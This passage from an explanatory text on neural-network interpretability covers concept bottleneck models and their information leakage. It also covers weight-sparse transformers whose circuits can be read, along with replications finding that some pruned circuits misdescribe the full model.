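The model consists of two functions. The first, *g*, maps the input *x* to *k* numbers, one for each concept, and the second, *f*, maps those numbers to the prediction, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). A designer can turn almost any image network into a concept bottleneck by resizing one layer to *k* units and adding a loss term that penalizes the difference between each unit and the label of its concept. In Koh's bird model, *g* is a large image network and *f* is a single linear layer, so nearly all of the computation stays opaque. Training requires concept labels for every example, but the trained model predicts the concepts itself.

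Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two functions:

- *Independent* training fits *g* to predict the concept labels from the images, and fits *f* to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Only at test time does *f* receive the predictions of *g*.
- *Sequential* training fits *g* in the same way and then fits *f* to the predictions of *g*, so *f* can adapt to the mistakes that *g* makes.
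- *Joint* training fits both functions at once.

The joint loss has two parts,

L = L<sub>Y</sub>( f(g(x)), y ) + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> L<sub>C</sub>( g<sub>j</sub>(x), c<sub>j</sub> ).

The first term measures the error in the answer *y*, and the second adds up the errors in the concepts *c<sub>j</sub>*. λ sets the weight of the concept errors. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network, while a very large λ makes joint training behave like sequential training.

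### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The second was identifying which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For the knee task, the table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

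| Model | Knees: RMSE of the grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the bottlenecks did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. On the bird task, the joint bottleneck was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two were more than 6 points less accurate. The network in the last row is arguably a fairer comparison, because it learned from the same concept labels but did not have to base its answer on the predicted concepts alone. It beat the joint bottleneck by 3.7 points on the bird task.

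A bottleneck can help when data are scarce, because *f* has fewer inputs to learn from. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which *d* input numbers determine *k* concepts linearly, and the concepts determine the answer linearly, with random noise of variance σ<sub>C</sub>² in the concepts and σ<sub>Y</sub>² in the answer. Given a lot of training data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, as a fraction of a standard model's, is at most

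( (k/d) σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>² ) / ( σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>² ).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ<sub>Y</sub>² = 1 and σ<sub>C</sub>² = 0.1, this comes to 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. The result assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that is relevant to the answer.

Both tasks come close to meeting that assumption. Radiologists use the ten signs to assign the arthritis grade. The bird attributes came from crowdworkers who often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. The experiments therefore show that a bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly in a favourable case, where the concepts nearly define the answer.

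Concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species of 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. A concept such as a red wing occurs in several species, and so against several backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

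### Correcting a concept

The design's main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. Male northern cardinals and male summer tanagers both have red wings, but the cardinal also has a crest and a black face. Suppose *f* is linear and, like the additive model for pneumonia deaths, adds up a score, in this case the log-odds of "cardinal rather than tanager". In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the network has missed a cardinal's crest because the bird has flattened it.

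| Concept | Prediction of *g* | Weight in *f* | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crest | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Black face | 0.40 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Constant | | | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Score | | | −1.8 | 2.2 |
| Probability of cardinal | | | 14% | 90% |

When a user sees the crest and raises its value from 0.20 to 1, the model's prediction changes from tanager to cardinal. She doesn't need to know what a cardinal is to make this correction. If she also sets "black face" to 1, the probability of cardinal rises to 98%.

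Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded values. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird accuracy also improved, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird figures are optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird has the typical attributes of its species.

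Correcting a concept changes the model's prediction but does not establish cause and effect in the knee. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its arthritis grade, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. The independent bottleneck gained most when Koh and colleagues corrected all the concepts, because its *f* had learned from true labels. In the joint bird model, the inputs to *f* are unbounded scores, which have no obvious "true" value, so they substituted very low or very high scores from the training data, which worked poorly. Corrections worked better in a version that passed probabilities between 0 and 1, but its species error was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%. In a joint knee model with λ set as low as 0.01, replacing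 predicted concepts with true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. This suggests that the predicted values carried information beyond the labeled concepts, since otherwise more accurate values should have helped.

### How a score of 0.73 can reveal the species

Suppose a model has only one concept in its bottleneck, "has a red wing", and must tell cardinals from tanagers, which are equally common in its training data. Both have red wings, so the true concept label is always yes and predicts the species no better than chance. But *g* might output 0.73 for every cardinal and 0.93 for every tanager, perhaps because cardinals' wings are a little duller. Both values round to yes, so concept accuracy is 100%. The second function can then compute 50 × (score − 0.83), which is −5 for cardinals and +5 for tanagers, and identify each species with more than 99% confidence.

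Joint training rewards this. The usual loss for a probability is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

| Scores for cardinal and tanager | Concept loss | Species loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.73 and 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, and the second row has the lower total loss at both settings. If λ were above about 3.7, the scores in that row would raise the total loss instead. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would still lower it until λ reached about 135, as long as the network could produce such precise values.

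This extra information is leakage, and it also explains how correcting a concept score can make the model's prediction wrong. If a user sees 0.73, confirms that the wing is red and sets the score to 1, the score rises above 0.83 and the model now calls the cardinal a tanager.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) formally defines *task leakage* using *mutual information*, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. A concept has task leakage if its predicted value reveals more about the answer than its true value does. In the example, the true value reveals nothing about the species, while the predicted value reveals one bit.

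The concept loss does not prevent leakage, because it trains each score to contain its concept but does not stop the score from containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) borrows two terms from information theory to describe representations. A representation is *sufficient* for a variable if it keeps all the information about that variable, and *minimal* if it keeps only that information. The concept loss pushes the scores towards being sufficient but does not make them minimal. Leakage therefore damages semantic faithfulness but leaves causal faithfulness intact.

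### Tests on trained models

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training knee models with only one of the ten concepts and comparing them with a model that received that concept's true value. Predictions from the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottlenecks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, only slightly worse than their 0.42 with all ten concepts, so a single number labelled "bone spurs" evidently carried most of the network's information about the knee. The independent and sequential models had errors between 0.56 and 0.79, close to those of predictions from the true values.

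Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a number in the network. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because the maps are themselves post-hoc explanations, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may not suit bottlenecks well. Another possible explanation is that all birds of a species share the same labels, so a network that recognises the species from the bird's head can work out the leg colour without looking at the leg.

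Sequential training can leak even though *g* is trained without the final task's labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained *g* on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. They then trained *f* to decide from these two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Without leakage, *f* should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

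The scores were informative because they measure confidence, which depends on how close an image lies to the concept's boundary. A 9 can look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "is a 4" score helps tell other digits apart. The amount of leakage also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. On an artificial task, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. Scores from a sequentially trained model reached 95.9%, but only 89.5% when Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1.

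Concepts can leak information even if they don't mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and, for each boundary, treated the side an image fell on as a concept. They then predicted whether a digit was odd or even from one such concept and from larger sets. Chance accuracy is 50%, and a network given the pixels scored 99%.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from fractional scores |
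|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The difference between the columns is leakage. The first column shows a separate problem, which is that meaningless concepts were useful even as yes-or-no values. Good predictions from a bottleneck are therefore weak evidence that its concepts are the right ones for the task.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured how leakage affects corrections. It used the bird photographs and records from 17,289 hospital patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 from concepts such as "mild fever", which adds one point, and "severe hypotension" (very low blood pressure), which adds three. *Soft* models pass fractional concept scores to *f*, while *hard* models pass only yes or no. In the table, concepts count as right only when the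 model gets all of them right.

| Model | Hospital: concepts right | Hospital: answer right | Birds: concepts right | Birds: answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
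| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint bird model with λ = 0.01 named 82.1% of the birds correctly but got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1% of them. The second figure makes the attribute predictions look worse than they were. In Koh's version of this model, each attribute was wrong only 3.1% of the time on average, and if such errors were independent, all 112 would be right for about 3% of birds. Havasi and colleagues found stronger evidence against the joint and sequential soft models when they replaced predicted concepts with true ones. The accuracy of these models fell quickly, and they still made mistakes when every concept was correct. The independent and hard models improved with each correction.

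### When the concept list is incomplete

Leakage matters most when the list of concepts omits something the answer depends on. If the designer makes each concept score represent only what its label describes, the model loses accuracy because it cannot use the missing information. But if training can adjust the scores freely, they end up encoding that information under labels that don't describe it.

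Mahinpei and colleagues built a small task that shows both outcomes. The input depends on three random numbers, and the answer is yes if at least two of them are positive. The concept list includes "the first is positive" and "the second is positive" but omits the third. The first two numbers settle the answer when they have the same sign, and otherwise it depends on the third. The two concepts alone therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, which a network trained on their true values reached. A joint bottleneck with the same two concepts scored over 90%. Each of its two scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. When Mahinpei and colleagues raised λ far enough, accuracy dropped sharply.

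Havasi and colleagues propose a *completeness score* to measure how much is missing,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where I stands for mutual information. The numerator is what the concepts reveal about the answer, and the denominator is what the concepts and the input reveal together. In the three-number task, the answer is worth one bit. The two concepts settle it half the time and reveal nothing the other half, so they supply half a bit. If the input determines the answer, C is 0.5, even though the list contains two of the three concepts needed.

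Mahinpei and colleagues tried giving the bottleneck a spare unit for the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn the third number. In some runs it picked up information about the first two instead. They also tested *concept whitening*, which makes the concept units uncorrelated with one another. Each unit's representation still contained information about other concepts, partly because uncorrelated quantities can be closely related. For example, a number that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square exactly.

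Mahinpei and colleagues also see a use for leakage. If fractional scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values, the list of concepts may be missing something, and an expert can look for a concept to add or refine. Leakage is therefore a useful warning during development, though it doesn't make the finished model's scores easier to trust.

### Yes-or-no concepts

A hard bottleneck rounds each concept score to yes or no, so cardinals and tanagers both get "yes" for "red wing". If these values always match the true concept labels, they contain no information beyond those labels. They can leak extra information only by being wrong on some inputs, and those errors lower concept accuracy.

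*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Soft scores gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage, while hard values reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected for unrelated concepts. But hard values also discard uncertainty. If a crest is half hidden, a score of 0.5 is more informative than a forced yes or no. To preserve this information, the paper's method runs the network many times with random units switched off and rounds the scores each time, so an uncertain concept comes out as yes in some runs and no in others. This improved accuracy on data with ambiguous or overlapping concepts but made no difference on a digit task.

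In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, plain hard concept models scored 3.2 points lower than the best joint model on birds and 1.4 points lower on the hospital data. Part of the gap arises because an ordinary bottleneck predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. A hard model that samples the two independently will get both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter, so half its samples describe impossible animals.

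The *autoregressive* model of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions for each new one. After sampling "fur", for example, it can give "scales" a probability near zero. The model nearly matched the joint model on birds and outperformed it on the hospital data. It also raised the share of birds with every attribute predicted correctly from 68.0% to 81.4%. Some of the success on birds may be because the hard bird models had a larger *f* than the soft ones, and because attributes that are identical within a species are unusually easy to predict from one another.

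The autoregressive model takes longer to train. Based on the timings that Havasi and colleagues report, training on the bird data took about 53 minutes for a soft model and 4.6 hours for the autoregressive one. On the hospital data, it rose from 8 minutes to nearly an hour. Corrections also become more complicated, because a new value for one concept should change the probabilities of the others, including those the model predicted earlier. The model handles this by drawing many combinations of concepts and giving more weight to those that fit the correction. Gao and colleagues describe a related design, the *stochastic* concept bottleneck, which learns a joint probability distribution over all the concepts. Neither design supplies information that is missing from the concept list.

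### Side channels

Designers can instead pass the missing information through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues considered this but saw that a user's corrections might then have little effect. For example, a user might change "crest" to no while the side channel still indicates a cardinal.

Havasi and colleagues built a side channel from unnamed yes-or-no variables, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. Eight such variables have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, so the channel could have bypassed the concepts completely, but in their tests it didn't. On the hospital data, correcting concepts helped as much as it did in a model trained on the full concept list. On the birds, the first one or two groups of corrections helped less, but further corrections closed the gap. These results are encouraging, but the design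 doesn't guarantee them on other tasks.

Their model can also run with the channel closed. A small extra network estimates the unnamed variables from the named concepts, and *f* uses these estimates in place of the real values. The prediction then depends only on the named concepts, and the drop in accuracy shows how much the model relied on the channel. Users can therefore choose between a more accurate prediction that the named concepts explain only partly and a less accurate one that they explain fully.

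*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts side channels as a direct route for leakage, but notes that accuracy can fall substantially without them. Readers can at least see that information in a side channel is unexplained, but may mistake information hidden in the "red wing" score for an explanation.

### Vectors in place of scores

A *concept embedding model* represents each concept by a vector, which has room for more detail than a single number. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, *v*<sup>+</sup> for "present" and *v*<sup>−</sup> for "absent", along with a probability *p* that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

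v = p v<sup>+</sup> + (1 − p) v<sup>−</sup>.

To correct a concept, a user sets *p* to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But *v*<sup>+</sup> depends on the image. For "has a red wing", it can point in different directions for cardinals and tanagers, and setting *p* to 1 doesn't remove that difference. Corrections are therefore less likely to destroy information the model needs, but the label describes only *p*. With vectors of 16 numbers, 112 concepts pass on 1,792 numbers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that embedding models may be even less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks, because richer representations tend to leak more.

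*Measuring What Matters* (2026) provides a small test of this claim. It reports two leakage scores. The first is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, averaged over concepts. The second is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do, averaged over pairs.

| Model | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
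|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic embeddings (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embeddings leaked nearly twice as much as the ordinary bottleneck. Each model was trained only once, so the small gap between the two embedding models means little. The energy-based model scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, and a low leakage score is reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

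An average over single concepts can also miss leakage spread across several concepts. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a network that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. If both scores vary a lot between photographs, neither score alone helps much to identify the animal, but comparing the two is enough to identify it.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure of leakage that works on groups of concepts. The measure ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starts with the least relevant, and checks at each step whether the predicted concepts outperform the true ones at predicting the answer. The paper illustrates leakage with a model that recognises men partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Ordinary testing can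 easily miss leakage because it does not directly lower a model's accuracy.

Estimating leakage requires training a predictor to find out what the scores reveal. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of predictor affected how stable their measure was, and that boosted trees were the most reliable. They tested mostly on artificial data, where they could control the leakage, and left real datasets to future work.

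### Concepts from other models

Labelling thousands of photographs with 112 attributes is expensive, and few datasets have such labels. *Label-free* bottlenecks use labels generated by other models instead. A language model can list the visible features of each species, and a model trained to match pictures with captions can score how well each photograph fits a phrase such as "a bird with a red wing". The designer then trains *g* to reproduce these scores.

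This makes a long concept list practical, but label quality now depends on the captioning model. That model may give a cardinal a high score for "red wing" because the bird looks like a cardinal, even if the wing is out of sight. The label then carries information about the species. A bottleneck that copied the label perfectly would show no leakage on the usual measures, because they treat the label as the truth, but its "red wing" score would still partly reflect whether the bird looks like a cardinal. Checking for this requires people to label at least a sample of the images. Koh's bird data have a similar flaw, since the majority vote marks a bird's wing as red whenever most of its species have red wings.

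*Post-hoc* bottlenecks also require less training. The designer finds a direction for each concept in the hidden states of an already trained image network, using either a modest set of labelled examples or a caption-matching model. She then trains a small linear *f* on how far each image lies along those directions. Despite the name, the resulting model passes the computation-path test, because *f* computes the new prediction from the concept scores.

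A network that has already been trained may not have kept the concepts in an easily readable form. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their ordinary bird network, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the trained bottlenecks. On the knee X-rays, the average RMSE for the concepts was 0.68 for the best probe and about 0.53 for the bottlenecks. Post-hoc designs can regain lost accuracy by adding a second predictor that uses the hidden states directly, as in some versions by Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023). However, that predictor is another side channel.

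## Networks with very few connections

A concept bottleneck has a readable layer of concepts, but the network that computes those concepts stays opaque. Another approach limits how many connections each neuron can have, without choosing any concepts in advance, so that a person can follow the connections one by one, work out what each neuron responds to, and name it. The names are guesses about a trained network, so they need testing, and the tests so far have been weaker than they first seemed.

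### Three kinds of sparsity

A short post by one of the developers of this approach, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, separates three properties:

- *Activation sparsity*: each feature is active on only a few inputs.
- *Weight sparsity*: most weights are exactly zero.
- *Circuit sparsity*: most features have no connection to most other features.

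A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. If only 10 neurons can be active at once, a reader has few neurons to examine for each example, but each neuron still depends on all 1,000 inputs. If instead only 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, each neuron depends on about 10 inputs, but all 1,000 neurons may be active at once.

Weight sparsity automatically produces circuit sparsity if the neurons and the coordinates of the hidden state are the features, though other methods can also produce sparse circuits. The post favours weight sparsity on the grounds that a weight of exactly zero guarantees that two units do not interact directly, and that clean circuits are worth the expensive training.

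Activation sparsity alone can make neurons readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 with the largest outputs stayed active at each position. Another language model then wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

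Individual predictions also depended on few neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. On 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer sufficed, and the median was 12. But each such circuit covers a single prompt, and it shows which neurons matter without showing how they compute their values, because each neuron still reads all 256 coordinates of the hidden state.

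### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied weight sparsity to whole transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained the models on Python code. Most had eight layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, which they call *residual channels*. Each training step makes an ordinary update to all the weights, including those at zero, then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

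The table shows one step with invented numbers, for four weights of which only two may be nonzero.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| After the update | 0.78 | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| After zeroing | 0.78 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Weight 3 has replaced weight 2. Training can therefore search for a good set of connections as well as good values for them.

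The model starts out dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron then has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. Leo Gao and colleagues also made activations mildly sparse, letting a quarter of the units at each location be active.

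One component stays dense, a table that adds a fixed amount to the logit of each possible next token, depending only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about four million entries, but each simply represents how readily one token follows another. Because the table stores common pairs, the sparse weights do not have to memorise them.

### Finding the circuit for a task

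Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so the team looked for the part that performs a single task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

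A circuit consists of *nodes* and *edges*. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a sublayer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, the team gave every node an on–off switch and trained the switches to minimise

(task loss) + α × (number of nodes left on),

where α sets the penalty for each node. A node that is off does not output zero. It outputs its average value over the training data, a procedure known as *mean ablation*. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the training procedure substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The search then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

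At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models, because the same number of nodes tends to have fewer edges between them when most weights are zero. Fewer edges leave less to read, but they do not prove that the model uses a simpler method.

Leo Gao and colleagues tested the circuits with two ablations. Freezing every node outside a circuit left the task loss at its target, while freezing only the nodes inside it severely damaged the model's performance on the task. The search had selected circuits for passing the first test, so the second is more independent evidence. It shows that performance on the task depends on these nodes, but it doesn't show that each node does what its label describes.

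### Closing strings and counting brackets

The team then tried to explain three circuits completely, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. The smallest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works as follows:

1. The opening token is a bracket followed by either a double or a single quotation mark. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer respond to it. One, a "quote detector", is positive for both kinds. The other, a "quote type" neuron, is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
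2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for earlier positions where the quote detector is active. It therefore attends to the opening token and mostly ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the value of the quote type neuron from that position to the current one.
4. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing quote, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

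Suppose the opening token gets an attention score of 6 and each of ten tokens inside the string gets 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening token receives e<sup>6</sup> / (e<sup>6</sup> + 10), or 98% of the attention. If the quote type is encoded as +1 for double and −1 for single, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines the answer.

This description covers how the circuit performs the task, but the network also uses the same parts for other things. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two middle neurons and two middle attention channels to the rest of the network. Only some of the circuit's nodes respond to a single thing across all the training data.

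The second circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head that attends equally to every token averages the detector's output over the whole context. The result goes into a residual channel that represents nesting depth. A later head promotes `]]` only when the depth value is high enough.

An average is a flawed way to count brackets, because it also depends on the number of tokens. The example below uses invented values, with a threshold of 0.07.

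| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]`, wrong |

Both kinds of error occurred in practice. A comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and very long nested lists made it use only one. The errors on long lists closely tracked the value in the depth channel and occurred in both the complete model and the isolated circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

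This is the best evidence that the team had understood something real, since their account predicted mistakes on inputs they had not used to find the circuit. The result for dense models only suggests that they also average over brackets, because other methods of counting could also degrade on long inputs.

The bracket circuit took more manual work than the string circuit. Leo Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition. The six channels in their account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace such a circuit without using examples of the task.

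They explained the third circuit only partly. It tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. When the code assigns a value to the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name to the value's position. When the name appears again, a later head uses the copied name to find that position and copies the value's type forward.

### How sparsity and size affect readability

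For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has both a lower loss and smaller circuits. It has more places to put its connections and fewer connections per neuron. For example, a layer with ten times as many possible weights has about three times as many neurons, so each neuron has about a third as many connections.

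More training lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Increasing activation sparsity improves the trade-off between loss and circuit size at first, then worsens it.

The direction of the trade-off also depends on how one measures readability. A node is easiest to explain if it is either on or off. The team forced the nodes in each circuit to take one of two values and measured how much worse the circuit performed. By this measure, models with *more* nonzero weights tended to do better, the opposite of the result for circuit size. Some nodes need more than two values, such as one in the bracket circuit that has separate levels for being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

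Leo Gao and colleagues could not keep their sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both problems as open. The readable circuits therefore come from small models that do simple tasks. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

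### Circuits that misdescribe the model

In 2026 a researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple English stories. The models had to choose a pronoun to match a name, choose "him" or "her" in sentences about two people, and decide whether a sentence should end in a question mark. The researcher measured circuit size in nodes, which removes the advantage sparse models get when edges are counted. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

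The circuits looked readable, but several tests showed that they did not describe what the full model was doing:

- *A nonsense task.* The researcher asked for the word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, which makes no sense in the sentences used. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.
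- *A missing step.* In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, and the circuit works only because the nodes it kept are nearly silent except on names.
- *Units that change role.* One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
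- *Wrong behaviour on new inputs.* The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, in which the pronoun had to match the first person. A circuit can solve these either by using the gender of the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that were almost always wrong on such sentences.

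The last result is the most damaging, because a reader who trusted one of those circuits would predict the opposite of what the model does. It also shows that searches differing only in their random starting point can produce incompatible explanations of the same model.

Part of the problem comes from *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Suppose a node adds 1 to the evidence for the right word in a hidden state of length 100. After rescaling, its contribution is 0.01. If pruning removes most other contributions and the length falls to 5, the same node contributes 0.2, 20 times as much. A few minor nodes can then produce a result that required many nodes in the full model. When the researcher held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They also predicted behaviour on new sentences better in a larger model, but worse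 in a smaller one.

The researcher concluded that the pruning method was at fault and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Unlike OpenAI, the researcher replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their average value, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but using them gave circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. OpenAI's circuits may therefore have fewer of these faults, though nobody has shown that they are free of them.

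Leo Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called *causal scrubbing*. It requires that an irrelevant node's value can be replaced with any value the node takes during training, and that two values with the same supposed meaning can be swapped. In early tests, they found even the first requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation.

Another researcher responded to the replication by proposing to remove random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of all of them at once. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit add +3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so pruning can treat them as irrelevant, but removing either one changes it by 3. Removing random subsets would reveal this. Searching for the most harmful subset would be a stricter test, but the search could also break a correct circuit by exploiting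 noise. One safeguard is to require the same subset for a whole batch of inputs.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a study of image networks, Zhang (2026) took two other precautions. The search scored each circuit on how well it reproduced the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, so a circuit got no credit for being right where the model was wrong. Zhang also limited the normalisation step so that it could not amplify the remaining nodes. Nobody has yet checked whether the sixteenfold advantage of sparse language models holds under such changes.

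### Reading one weight at a time

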